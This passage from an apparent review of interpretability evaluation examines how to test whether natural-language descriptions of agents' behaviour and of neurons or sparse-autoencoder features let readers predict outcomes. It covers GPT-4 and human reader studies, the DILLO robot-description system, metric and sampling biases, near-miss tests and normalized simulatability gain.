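Without behavioural information, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agents would go straight for rubble and victims. This is correct for a Rescue agent, so GPT-4 predicted correctly in 16 of 20 cases, compared with 17 when it had the decision-tree rules. The assumption is false for a Search agent, and GPT-4 was right in 6 of 20 cases, compared with 18 with the rules. Someone who had tested only Rescue agents would have concluded that the rules add almost nothing.

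The samples of past behaviour did not correct the assumption. None of the 20 explanations written from them identified the Search strategy on ambiguous steps, even though the evidence was in the prompt. People seem to start from the same assumption. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, an earlier version of the same work, noticed that their participants also often expected the agents to go for rubble and victims first. (A later section deals with how to measure such expectations.)

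#### Correct descriptions, wrong predictions, and the reverse

On steps where a Rescue agent was about to reach its goal, the descriptions based on the decision tree named the right strategy and goal in all 20 cases. Yet GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in only 8 of them, compared with 13 when it had no behavioural information. The researchers attribute this to the tree's rules, which concern the current action and seldom contain enough information to work out where the agent goes after clearing the rubble. A true description of the current action can therefore score badly when the reader has to predict the next one.

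Some predictions were right for the wrong reason. With samples of past behaviour, GPT-4 predicted 65% of the Fixed agents' next actions but never gave the right reason. It had inferred from them that the agents mostly move north and south, and that an agent in the northernmost row can't go further north. For Search agents with a distant goal, descriptions written without behavioural information led to the right action in 13 of 20 cases and the right reason in 5. Scoring only the action would have made these descriptions look moderately good.

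This experiment is better evidence about what information a describer needs than about how descriptions should be worded. GPT-4 was both describer and reader, and it made each prediction in a follow-up to its own explanation, so it could presumably still use the rules or observations from the first prompt. A separate reader who saw only the finished text might have done worse. Each cell also has so few cases that a difference of 0.05 is a single case, but the difference between 6 and 18 on the ambiguous Search steps is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

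None of these descriptions came from an agent's internal state. The tree imitates what the agent does, so two agents with very different internals would get the same tree if they always acted alike.

#### The 29 participants

The researchers also tested 29 people, mostly university students, on the same search-and-rescue task. Participants watched an animation of an agent's moves without being told which behaviour it followed, and predicted its next action. They then read a description, marked anything in it that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again. The description came from GPT-4 given the decision-tree rules, GPT-4 given samples of past behaviour, a template that listed the rules, or a human expert.

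Participants predicted significantly better with GPT-4's tree-based descriptions than with the samples-based descriptions, the template or no description. It is unclear how much better, because the main text and the appendix attach different labels to the same three results. For the comparison with no description, the main text gives an odds ratio of 4.0 and the appendix gives 14.2. Someone who would be right half the time without a description would be right 80% of the time with one if the odds ratio is 4.0, and 93% of the time if it is 14.2.

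Participants also predicted better with the tree-based descriptions than with the samples-based ones. They got a second look at the same case with both kinds, so the second look, which could help even without a useful description, doesn't explain this difference. There was no significant difference between the tree-based descriptions and the expert's. This is weak evidence that those two are equally good, because it rests on only 16 cases in which one kind led to a correct prediction and the other didn't.

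When GPT-4 was the reader, the researchers found no significant correlation between the rate of false statements in the descriptions and the accuracy of its predictions. False statements also made no significant difference to the human participants' accuracy in any comparison. A description can place rubble in the wrong room and still convey that the agent is looking for rubble. A good action score therefore doesn't show that the individual claims in a description are true.

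Participants didn't reliably catch the errors either. Whether they marked a statement as false was not significantly related to whether it was false (odds ratio 1.62, 95% interval about 0.3 to 10). The study is too small to rule out that people can spot some errors.

Participants predicted much better with the tree-based descriptions than with the samples-based ones, but they did not significantly prefer them. In interviews, some said they had noticed that a description didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it might be true of some other agent. This is a good reason to score descriptions by prediction instead of asking people which ones they find helpful.

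### DILLO: describing the outcome of a robot's next moves

*Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani and colleagues, 2026) presents DILLO, a system that uses internal states from the control networks of simulated robot arms. A control network turns what the robot observes into a latent state and then proposes a short series of actions. DILLO receives the latent state and the planned actions, but no image. It writes a description of what will happen, such as "the gripper goes left and forward, starting to approach the ball", and a verdict on whether the plan helps with the task. If the verdict is negative, the robot can choose another plan.

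Pappa and colleagues used a larger teacher model to generate the descriptions for training DILLO. The teacher received images of what happened when the robot carried out the plan, the exact positions of the gripper and the object, and whether the attempt succeeded. They then trained a small language model to produce the same text from only the latent state and planned actions. They call DILLO a world model, but the latents come from control networks that have no world model of their own.

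The DILLO paper also stresses that DILLO predicts physical consequences and doesn't explain the robot's reasoning. Its description is already a prediction, so it only needs to be compared with what happened.

#### A parser in place of the reader

For this comparison, Pappa and colleagues use a parser that searches the text for certain words and fills in up to eight labels. Four describe the gripper's movement: left or right, forward or backward, up or down, and whether it is approaching the object. The other four describe the object's movement along the same three axes and its progress towards the target. A second program works out the true labels from the positions in the simulator before and after the move. The text-to-observation score is the share of labels that match.

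A parser has no background information about robots or drawers, so it can't fill gaps in the description with common sense as GPT-4 or a person would. This removes one of the main problems with readers. But the parser skips any slot that the description doesn't mention, so leaving something out doesn't lower the score.

Suppose the gripper moves left, forward and down while the ball stays still, and the description is "The gripper moves left and backward. The ball remains in place." The parser gets one gripper direction right and one wrong, and it marks the ball as stationary on all three axes, all correctly. The score is 4 out of 5, or 0.8. By the same rules, "The ball remains in place" alone would score 3 out of 3, although it contains nothing about what the robot is doing.

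#### Results for and against

The comparison models got the current observation and the task, either with three worked examples or with none. A captioning model also got the observation from after the move, so it only had to describe what had already happened. These are the scores on the three MetaWorld tasks for the larger version of DILLO and comparison models of about the same size:

| Task | DILLO | Worked examples | No examples | Captioner that sees the outcome |
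|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 0.586 | 0.501 | 0.540 | 0.626 |
| Sweep-Into | 0.554 | 0.630 | 0.687 | 0.725 |
| Drawer-Open | 0.705 | 0.555 | 0.553 | 0.609 |

DILLO did best on Drawer-Open, even against the captioner. Pappa and colleagues take this as a sign that the latent state predicts the outcome better than the future image does. A simpler explanation is that DILLO had trained on thousands of words in the teacher's style, while the captioner had only a prompt and three examples. A model that has the positions before and after the move and still scores 0.609 is probably describing the move badly, or in words that the parser misses.

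On Sweep-Into, DILLO scored lower than all three comparison models, including one that saw neither the outcome nor any examples. The smaller version of DILLO beat its comparison models on all three tasks, though on Sweep-Into it led the model without examples by only 0.562 to 0.528. Pappa and colleagues also report scores for LIBERO, a second set of robot tasks. Their supplement lists identical numbers for a different measure, which compares DILLO's text with the teacher's, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

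#### How much the planned actions give away

Unlike the comparison models, DILLO was given the planned actions. These are instructions for moving the arm, so they probably come close to determining the gripper's direction, which accounts for three of the eight slots. A system with no access to the latent state might therefore get a reasonable score by putting the planned actions into words.

Pappa and colleagues' hypothesis is about the latent state $z$ and the planned actions $a$ together. They propose that the pair carries about as much information about the outcome $y$ as the full series of images does. Information here means how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it splits into two parts:

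$$I(z, a;\, y) = I(a;\, y) + I(z;\, y \mid a)$$

The total has two parts: what the actions reveal on their own, and what the latent state adds once the actions are known. Only the second part can count toward the score of a description of the latent state. The total could be high even if the latent state added very little.

Training a version of DILLO without the latent state and comparing the scores would directly test how much of each description comes from that state. The supplement contains several ablations (experiments that remove part of a system), but none removes the latent state or the actions. They test the stages of training and the value of writing descriptions, and they measure how often the robot completes its task. On LIBERO, the robots succeeded 74.7% of the time without DILLO, 78.9% with the larger version, and 72.2% with a version that learned to give only the verdict.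 Learning to write descriptions therefore seems to make the verdicts more useful.

The latent state probably adds information, since the commands alone don't determine whether the gripper will touch the ball. The best places to look for it would be the slots for the object's movement and its progress towards the target. But Pappa and colleagues report only one score for all the slots together, and "stationary" may often be the right answer for the object's movement anyway.

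### Predicting the effect of a change

A fairer comparison gives the reader the same information with and without the description. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets this out for language models that answer questions. The reader $P$ first sees the original input $x$, the model's answer $y$ and the changed input $x_{\text{cf}}$, and predicts the new answer. It then predicts again with the explanation $e$ added:

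$$\hat{y}^{(1)} = P(x, y, x_{\text{cf}}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x_{\text{cf}})$$

Any improvement from the first prediction to the second is due to the explanation. The equivalent for DILLO would be to give both sides the planned actions.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, made a comparison of this kind using descriptions of internal activity. They studied language models that mostly answer ordinary user prompts. One, Gemma-3-27B, misread the range of a random number in a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They collected many such cases by having another model look for unexpected behaviour and test edits to the prompt.

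The reader, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the original exchange and a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit had shifted the frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the shift was 15 points or less. The false claims were fairly plausible, because each was about an edit that the investigating model had selected for testing.

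In some runs, the reader could also use one of three tools that describe the model's internal activity in words. One was a natural language autoencoder, the kind Anthropic used to describe Claude's states. Another answered questions about the activity, and the third listed the active sparse-autoencoder features with their descriptions. None of the tools improved the reader's predictions for either model studied, and the result was the same with readers from two other companies.

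The tools' output changed the reader's answers and sometimes improved them, but cases where the output was misleading or missed what mattered cancelled out the improvements. The text usually mentioned both the thing that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected them. The autoencoder text explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

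Karvonen and colleagues note that the same kinds of tools have helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide a secret or an odd habit. In those tests, a reader can often succeed just by noticing a concept in the description that is not in the prompt. In the new test, the cause was usually in the prompt, so the reader could see it without any tool. The highest possible score is also unknown, because it may be impossible to predict the effect of some edits without running them.

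For an agent, the equivalent experiment would be to move the door in the maze and see whether the agent still walks to the same corner. A description like "the agent has the key and sees the door" might be true and still not help a reader predict the result, because the reader also has to know whether the agent is walking towards the door or towards the place where doors usually are.

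## Choosing test cases and metrics when most outcomes are common

In the maze recording, a reader without a description can correctly predict 70% of the agent's actions by always answering "forward", and the unit's activity on 95% of steps by always answering "off". When one outcome is this common, a score can depend more on the choice of test cases and scoring formula than on the description.

Suppose an agent holds a key on 200 of 1,000 steps, and a unit fires on 50 of those 200 steps and on no others. The description "This unit fires when the agent holds the key" is false, because the unit is off for the other 150 steps with the key. A reader who applies it literally answers "on" for all 200 steps with the key and "off" for the remaining 800, and is right on 850 steps, an accuracy of 0.85. Always answering "off" requires no description and has an accuracy of 0.95, so a half-true description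 scores worse on accuracy than no description.

Other metrics separate the reader's two possible errors, which are false alarms ("on" when the unit is silent) and misses ("off" when it fires). Precision is the share of "on" answers that are right, and recall is the share of firings that the reader catches:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}} = \frac{50}{200} = 0.25, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}} = \frac{50}{50} = 1$$

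The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either is low. Balanced accuracy is 0.92, the average of the success rates on firing steps (100%) and silent steps (84%).

Suppose the experimenter tests the same description on all 50 firing steps but only 50 randomly chosen silent steps. On average, the agent holds the key on about 8 of those silent steps.

| Metric | All 1,000 steps | 50 firing and 50 random silent steps |
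|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy of always answering "off" | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Correlation | 0.46 | 0.85 |

The description and the reader are the same in both columns, but the correlation nearly doubles and precision more than triples. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.92 because it depends only on the success rate within each group, regardless of group size. It therefore does not reflect that three out of four "on" answers are wrong over the full recording.

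The problem gets much worse for rarer units. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical sparse-autoencoder feature activates in less than 0.01% of contexts. Suppose a feature activates in one context in 10,000, and its description fits that context but also 1% of the others. Over 10,000 contexts, the description would produce one hit and about 100 false alarms, so its precision would be about 1%. In a test with 100 active and 100 inactive contexts, the numbers Paulo and colleagues used, the same description would produce about one false alarm, so precision and balanced accuracy would both be at least 99%.

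### Top-and-random and random-only sampling

Bills and colleagues mix strongly activating excerpts with random ones, which researchers call top-and-random sampling. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the score, and explain that people use it because it makes scores less noisy with little compute. If a feature fires in one of every 10,000 contexts, a random sample of 100 contexts has only about a 1% chance of including a firing. Without a firing, the correlation is undefined.

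A top-and-random score mostly measures whether the description helps a reader tell the unit's strongest cases from ordinary ones. This is useful to someone who sees the unit fire strongly and wants to know what the input probably contains. A random-only score measures how well the description predicts the unit's activity on everyday data, which is useful to someone who wants to know in advance when the unit will fire.

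A few random cases will rarely expose a false alarm. Huang and colleagues give the example of an imaginary neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The original score used five top excerpts and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the five random excerpts have only a 0.5% chance of including one. Without one, nothing in the test contradicts the description, and it can get a perfect score.

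*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) still uses a very small test set, scoring each feature's description on four active and four inactive contexts. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of active contexts that fit the description and the share of inactive ones that don't. In the maze, four random silent steps would all lack the key about half the time, and the false description would then get a perfect score. *Beyond Token Scale* averages over 1,000 features, which removes much of the luck but not the bias towards broad descriptions.

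Experimenters can oversample firing cases and still estimate precision if they correct for the sampling, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* notes. In the maze, each of the 50 sampled silent steps stands for 19 silent steps in the recording. Eight false alarms in the sample therefore represent about 152, and the corrected precision is 50 out of 202, or 0.25. This estimate is noisy. Five false alarms in the sample would give 0.34, and 11 would give 0.19.

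For very rare features, the correction needs far more inactive cases than most tests include. If a reader makes no false alarms in 100 random inactive contexts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). For the one-in-10,000 feature, a 3% rate would mean a precision below 1%. Showing that precision is at least 50% would take about 30,000 inactive contexts with no false alarms.

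### The 2023 audit of GPT-2's best descriptions

On the even sample, the false maze description has a correlation of 0.85, above the 0.8 that OpenAI took to indicate a good description. Huang and colleagues audited 300 GPT-2 XL descriptions that had all scored at least 0.8, and many had similar faults.

To find false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by each description and write a sentence containing each word or phrase, then checked whether the neuron fired. To find misses, they searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

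Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. The descriptions contained real information, since F1 was zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. The test gives a rare phrase as much weight as a common one, so the precision figure does not estimate precision on ordinary text.

Among the 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. This is weaker evidence against the original score than it looks, because the original scores were all between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation to correlate with F1.

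The errors often showed what a description had missed. One neuron, described as responding to "days of the week", also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and tended to stay silent on weekdays that did not. Another, described as responding to small or minor changes, fired about as much on big or major ones. At least 6 of the 100 descriptions that the researchers inspected for misses had this problem with opposites. In most cases, however, the unexplained firings had no obvious connection to the description.

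#### What happened when the researchers changed the neurons

For their intervention tests, Huang and colleagues used sentences such as "The capital of Canada is", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Ottawa". They ran the same sentence with another country, copied the values of selected neurons from that run into the Canadian one, and checked whether the model now named the other country's capital. They designed two such tasks for each of several common concepts, including numbers, verbs and places.

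The neurons were chosen in three ways: by the score of a description that mentioned the concept, by how closely the neuron's activity followed the relevant words, or at random. Neurons with high-scoring descriptions did better than random ones only for numbers, and even then far worse than neurons chosen by their activity.

The choice of neurons was therefore at least part of the problem. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. That 20% is still hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

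The intervention test also measured something the descriptions were not written to predict, because GPT-4 had data only on when each neuron fired, not on what happened when someone changed it. Paulo and colleagues later studied sparse-autoencoder features in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, a newer language model, and scored descriptions of how the features affect its output. These scores were slightly lower for features whose firing was easier to describe. One feature made the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple pattern. A poor activity score can therefore mean that the experimenter described what activates a unit when its effect on the output would have been easier to describe.

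### Later tests of the metrics

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* attributes the gap between the high correlations and the modest F1 scores to top-and-random sampling. It tested 18 metrics by starting with correct labels for the inputs that contain a unit's concept, then either removing half of those labels at random or adding as many wrong ones. A usable metric's score should fall in both cases. The table gives the share of units for which each metric's score did, averaged over eight sets of units in image and language models.

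| Metric | Half the labels removed | As many wrong labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, random inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

The added labels imitate a description that is too broad, like "holds the key". For about 40% of units, doubling the labels this way made no noticeable difference to the top-and-random correlation. With random inputs, the same formula almost always gave a lower score. Replacing the random extra labels with a real broader category gave nearly identical results.

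Most of the failures happen because the units fire rarely. In simulations with units that fire on more than 10% of inputs, adding wrong labels lowered every metric except recall. As the units fired less often, the drop in accuracy, balanced accuracy and several other metrics shrank towards zero.

The researchers recommend correlation on random inputs, F1 and a few related metrics, and stress that passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient. F1 also depends on the mix of cases, as the maze example shows, so a good metric doesn't make up for a test set with too few false alarms.

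### Near misses

EleutherAI discusses a language-model feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, with high recall but low precision. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, because it leaves out "won't" and so has low recall despite high precision. Random passages that don't activate the feature mostly don't contain "stop", so a reader with the broad description correctly rejects nearly all of them. The useful non-activating test cases are near misses such as "the bus stop" or "please stop", which fit the broad description.

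In the maze, the near misses are the 150 steps on which the agent has the key and the door is out of view. If the experimenter uses 50 of these as the silent cases, a reader with the false description answers "on" every time. That reader's balanced accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.50, the same as guessing, while a reader with the true rule answers every case correctly.

Precision is 0.50 on this test but 0.25 on the full recording, because the test contains equal numbers of near misses and firings, while the recording contains three near misses for every firing. A near-miss test therefore shows whether a description captures a particular distinction, but it doesn't estimate how often the description will be wrong in practice.

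Researchers have several ways to find near misses. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) selects sentences that resemble those on which a feature fires, but on which it doesn't fire, and reports that these expose false descriptions more effectively. EleutherAI tried passages on which a similar feature fires, but its early method didn't properly handle passages on which both features fire.

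*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) gives another reason to compare similar features. Experts had hand-labelled 722 features of two language models, and 101 of these had the label "plural nouns". The label may be true of all 101, but a reader can't use it to predict which one will fire. McCann proposes taking a passage on which only the described feature fires and one on which only a similar feature fires, and asking which passage fits the description better. A description that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5.

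McCann didn't test this proposal on a reader, and it would fail for the maze unit. If a second unit fires whenever the agent holds the key, the original unit never fires alone. The experimenter would have to compare steps where both units fire with steps where only the second one does.

Another option is to generate new inputs that fit the description and see whether the unit fires. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight features that fired on none of the newly written passages, even though their descriptions scored over 0.9 on a standard test. For three of them, the cause may be how the passages were written, since the relevant words came right at the start. A generator working from a broad description may also never write the cases where that description fails.

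This is easier with an agent in a simulator, because the experimenter can give the maze agent the key and put a wall in front of the door. Which changes are fair depends on what the description claims. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes this point about language: a feature for a grammatical pattern should still activate when the words change, but a feature for a particular word need not. Likewise, changing the key's colour is a good test of "holds the key" but not of "holds the yellow key".

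### What to print beside the score

The results for each unit should include precision and recall, either measured on a random sample or corrected for how the cases were sampled, along with the unit's base rate and the number of firings tested. If the description is supposed to predict how strongly the unit fires, the results should also include the correlation on random cases. The false-alarm rate on near misses should be reported separately. For the false maze description, it is 100%, compared with 16% on all silent steps.

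The best trivial predictor depends on the metric. For accuracy, it always gives the most common answer, usually "off". For precision, recall and F1, it always answers "on", which gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of firing cases. In the maze, always answering "on" gives an F1 of about 0.10 over the full recording but 0.67 on the even sample, so the trivial predictor has to be scored on the same test cases as the description.

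For actions, accuracy should be reported with the accuracy of always guessing the most common action, and with the success rate for each action. For example, a reader of some description might predict 76% of the maze agent's moves, compared with 70% for always answering "forward". If the reader correctly predicts 680 of the 700 forward moves and 80 of the 300 others, they still miss almost three quarters of the other moves. Agents also often repeat themselves, so "the same action as last time" may be a stronger baseline than "forward".

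The robot system DILLO shows why these comparisons matter. When Pappa and colleagues score its descriptions, they use the label "static" for any direction in which the gripper or object barely moves. They compare DILLO with other models but not with a baseline that always guesses the most common label, and they don't report how often each label occurs.

The missing baseline could be high, especially because the parser skips anything the text leaves out. If "static" was the right answer for 60% of the ball's direction labels in the Soccer task, repeating the sentence "The ball remains in place" for every case would score 0.60, slightly above the 0.586 scored by the larger version of DILLO. A fairer baseline would fill in every label with its most common value.

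The same question applies to DILLO's verdicts on whether a plan helps with the task. Pappa and colleagues report an average accuracy of 91.4% for the larger version, over the three MetaWorld tasks only, and they don't say what share of the plans were good. They also compared verdicts with human judgements on 60 MetaWorld episodes, balanced between good and bad outcomes, and found 84.1% agreement. If that figure covers both kinds of episode, as the supplement implies, it would be clearly better than a constant answer. But the main text describes it as agreement with people's *positive* assessments, and on those alone, always answering "positive" would score 100%.

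## Measuring what the reader would have predicted without the description

Always answering "forward" correctly predicts 70% of the maze agent's steps. A real reader would do better even without a description, because anyone who knows that the agent has to carry a key to a door can guess that it will usually walk towards the key and then towards the door. The reader prior is what a reader already expects from general knowledge of the task, and it predicts a competent agent well.

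Both people and language models tend to expect sensible behaviour. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) models how people interpret others' actions, and assumes they expect an agent to be roughly rational and to pursue its goals efficiently. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models predict people's choices in about 9,800 gambling problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payout, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o gave answers closer to what the people had chosen.

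Human readers probably share this prior. In a second task, GPT-4o inferred people's preferences from their choices, and its inferences correlated at 0.97 with other people's.

The prior is less useful when the task is unfamiliar. In *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models an account of a task and an agent's recent states, actions and rewards, but nothing about the agent's internal state. The models predicted the next action better than chance when the agent was driving a car up a hill, but did worse when it was swinging a jointed pendulum or moving objects with a robot arm. Lu and colleagues suspect that common sense about cars and hills helped. Even in the car task, the agent sometimes made moves that a human reviewer thought illogical, and a reader who expects sensible behaviour will get those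 wrong.

### The baseline, the gain and NSG

To find out how much the prior achieves, the experimenter has the same reader predict the same cases with everything except the description. The reader's accuracy is then the no-description baseline, $A_0$. If $A_1$ is the accuracy with the description, the simulatability gain is the difference between them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the largest gain that the baseline left possible, which gives the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

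$$\text{gain} = A_1 - A_0, \qquad \text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

An NSG of 1 means the reader makes no errors with the description, and 0 means the description doesn't help. A negative NSG means the reader does worse with the description than without it.

Suppose the maze agent tends to walk to the corner where doors usually are, even when the door is somewhere else. This takes it off the sensible route on 100 of the 1,000 steps. A reader without a description predicts 82% of the agent's actions correctly. With a description that mentions the corner, the reader predicts 88% correctly.

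| Steps | Without description | With description | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on the sensible route | 800 of 900 (88.9%) | 820 of 900 (91.1%) | 2.2 points | 0.20 |
| Agent off the sensible route | 20 of 100 (20%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 points | 0.50 |
| All steps | 820 of 1,000 (82%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) | 6 points | 0.33 |

Two thirds of the improvement comes from a tenth of the steps. If the agent had left the route on only 10 steps in 1,000, with the same accuracies on each kind of step, the overall improvement would have been 2.6 points and the NSG 0.22. Both would have been lower because the agent's habit would have affected fewer steps, even though the description would have been just as informative about it.

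The experimenter should therefore report the off-route steps separately, and has to pick them without looking at the reader's answers. A program that computes the shortest route could pick them. If the experimenter picked the steps that the reader got wrong, the baseline on those steps would be zero, so even a reader who answered at random the second time would seem to have learned something.

The gain is also a net figure. A gain of 60 could mean that the description corrected 60 wrong predictions and made no right ones wrong, or that it corrected 90 and made 30 right ones wrong. The second description would be riskier to rely on, so both counts are worth reporting.

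#### What the baseline reader should see

Changing what the reader sees in the baseline can reverse a ranking, as Mayne and colleagues found when they had readers predict language models' answers. In their main test, the reader always saw the model's answer to an original question before predicting its answer to a similar one, and the smallest of the six Qwen 3 models had the lowest NSG. When the researchers left the original answer out of the baseline, the same model had the highest NSG. It gives nearly the same answer to every question, so seeing any one answer makes the others much easier to predict. Similarly, if only the reader with the description learns the maze agent's last move, the description will get credit for information that was already in the recording.

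A model can predict with and without the description in separate prompts, but a person can't forget a description after reading it. People who predict each case twice, like the participants in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, may improve just because of the second look. The alternative is to use separate groups, as in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, which randomly assigned 37 people to receive explanations and 33 to receive none. This avoids the second look, but chance differences between the groups add noise.

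#### When NSG becomes unstable

NSG becomes unstable when the baseline is close to 100%, because the gain is then divided by a very small number. Suppose the experimenter knows the gain to within 2 points. With a baseline of 82%, NSG is known to within about 0.11. With a baseline of 98%, it is known only to within 1.0, so the description could be anything from useless to perfect. If the baseline is 100%, NSG is undefined.

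Physics teachers use the same formula to compare students' test scores before and after a course, and they have known about these problems for years. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, point out that the values run from minus infinity to 1, so a few large negative values can dominate an average. It is safer to compute one NSG from the total correct predictions over all episodes than to average a separate NSG for each episode.

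The formula was meant to make groups with different starting scores comparable, but it doesn't fully succeed. In data on 4,551 students, Nissen and colleagues found that it favoured groups that started with high scores, though earlier studies disagreed about the direction of the bias. The choice between gain and NSG can also change which description looks better. In Mayne and colleagues' results, explanations by Gemini 3 Pro produced a slightly larger gain than those by Gemini 3 Flash (8.1 points against 7.8), but Flash had the higher NSG (31% against 28%) because readers already predicted it better without explanations. Papers that report an NSG should also report readers' accuracy with and without the explanations.

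Dividing by $1 - A_0$ also assumes that perfect prediction is possible, which it isn't if the agent picks some of its actions at random. Suppose the maze agent takes its most likely action only 94% of the time. No reader could then reliably do better than 94%, so the description added 6 of the 12 available points, which is half rather than a third. Mayne and colleagues estimated such a ceiling by asking two models the same questions repeatedly. Always predicting a model's most common answer to each question would have given an NSG of 78% for one model and 91% for the other. The measured values were about 35% for both, so random variation accounted for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

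### Model readers that relied on their priors

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, published in September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues show how well a model reader can predict from its prior alone. They studied text classifiers rather than agents. Each classifier labelled texts such as film reviews, news articles or short biographies, and the readers had to predict its labels. For example, a classifier might label a biography as that of a dentist, a physician or a surgeon.

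The researchers tried three kinds of explanation. The first used a sparse autoencoder or a similar method to split the classifier's internal activity into components, and gave the reader a list of typical words for each. The second showed which words in some example texts had most influenced the classifier. The third was a short justification by another language model. The reader got the explanations before the test, and never got one for the text whose label it had to predict.

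#### High scores from class names alone

The classifier was wrong on half of the selected cases, so a reader who always gave the true label would score 0.5. This should have stopped readers from scoring well just by being good at the task. But readers given the task and the class names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

To score 0.7, a reader has to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if it matches every correct answer. The readers had no information about this particular classifier, so they probably matched its errors because the same texts mislead both, such as a surgeon's biography that reads like a physician's. Including many of the classifier's errors in the test set therefore doesn't remove the reader prior, because the prior can include the same mistakes.

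The explanations added little. For three of the four readers, average scores were between about 0.64 and 0.68, and the word lists generally raised them by one to three points, an NSG of roughly 0.03 to 0.09. The justifications did not reliably improve scores. The fourth reader, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations than with examples alone.

The content of the explanations seemed to make little difference. For the dentist class, one method's leading word list was about scholarship, professors and faculty, and the prompt presented it as evidence against "dentist". Another method's list included "Dentistry" and "teeth", yet both methods averaged 0.712 on the set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons.

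With only the class names, all four readers gave the true label for more than 90% of one set of film reviews but matched the classifier on only about half. They were apparently judging the reviews rather than predicting the classifier's output. Telling a reader to reproduce that output even when the reader disagreed with it generally lowered the scores.

Poché and colleagues propose that readers mostly solve the task directly and make only small adjustments for the explanation. They acknowledge that the explanations may instead have contained little that the readers didn't already know. Their results don't settle which is true. The clearest gains came on texts where the reader had to tell apart similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, and the baseline was lower. Both accounts fit this result, because a reader who finds the task hard has more to learn from the explanation and more reason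 to use it.

#### Hiding the class names

One remedy is to replace the class names with labels like "Class_0", so the reader has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with a baseline whose explanation of each prediction is just the class name, such as "surgeon" for a text the classifier labelled as a surgeon's biography.

This baseline beat every real explanation method. It scored 13.8 points above no explanation and 2.2 points above the best of the real methods. When the class names were visible, it scored within 0.2 points of no explanation. It contains nothing about how the classifier decides, and only helps the reader decode the labels. In the maze, an experimenter who renamed the actions "action 1" to "action 4" would have the same problem with the description "action 3 takes the agent towards the door". (The next section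 deals with descriptions that give away answers.)

Poché and colleagues used readers of at most 15 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards, and had them answer without reasoning first. The readers had also almost certainly seen these kinds of text in training. A stronger reader might use an explanation better, but it might also need it less. To give explanations more chance to matter, the researchers recommend using unfamiliar or difficult tasks and an even larger share of the classifier's errors.

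### Language models' explanations of their own answers

Mayne and colleagues found much larger gains. They tested explanations that language models wrote for their own answers, not text produced from recordings of the models' internal states. Eighteen models from five families answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave a company. In most of the seven datasets, each test case was another real record that differed from the original in at most two details. There were 7,000 such pairs.

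Five models served as readers, four of which were also among the 18 models whose answers were predicted. Each reader saw the original case, the model's answer and a new case, then predicted the model's answer to the new case with and without the explanation. The explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with NSGs of 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%.

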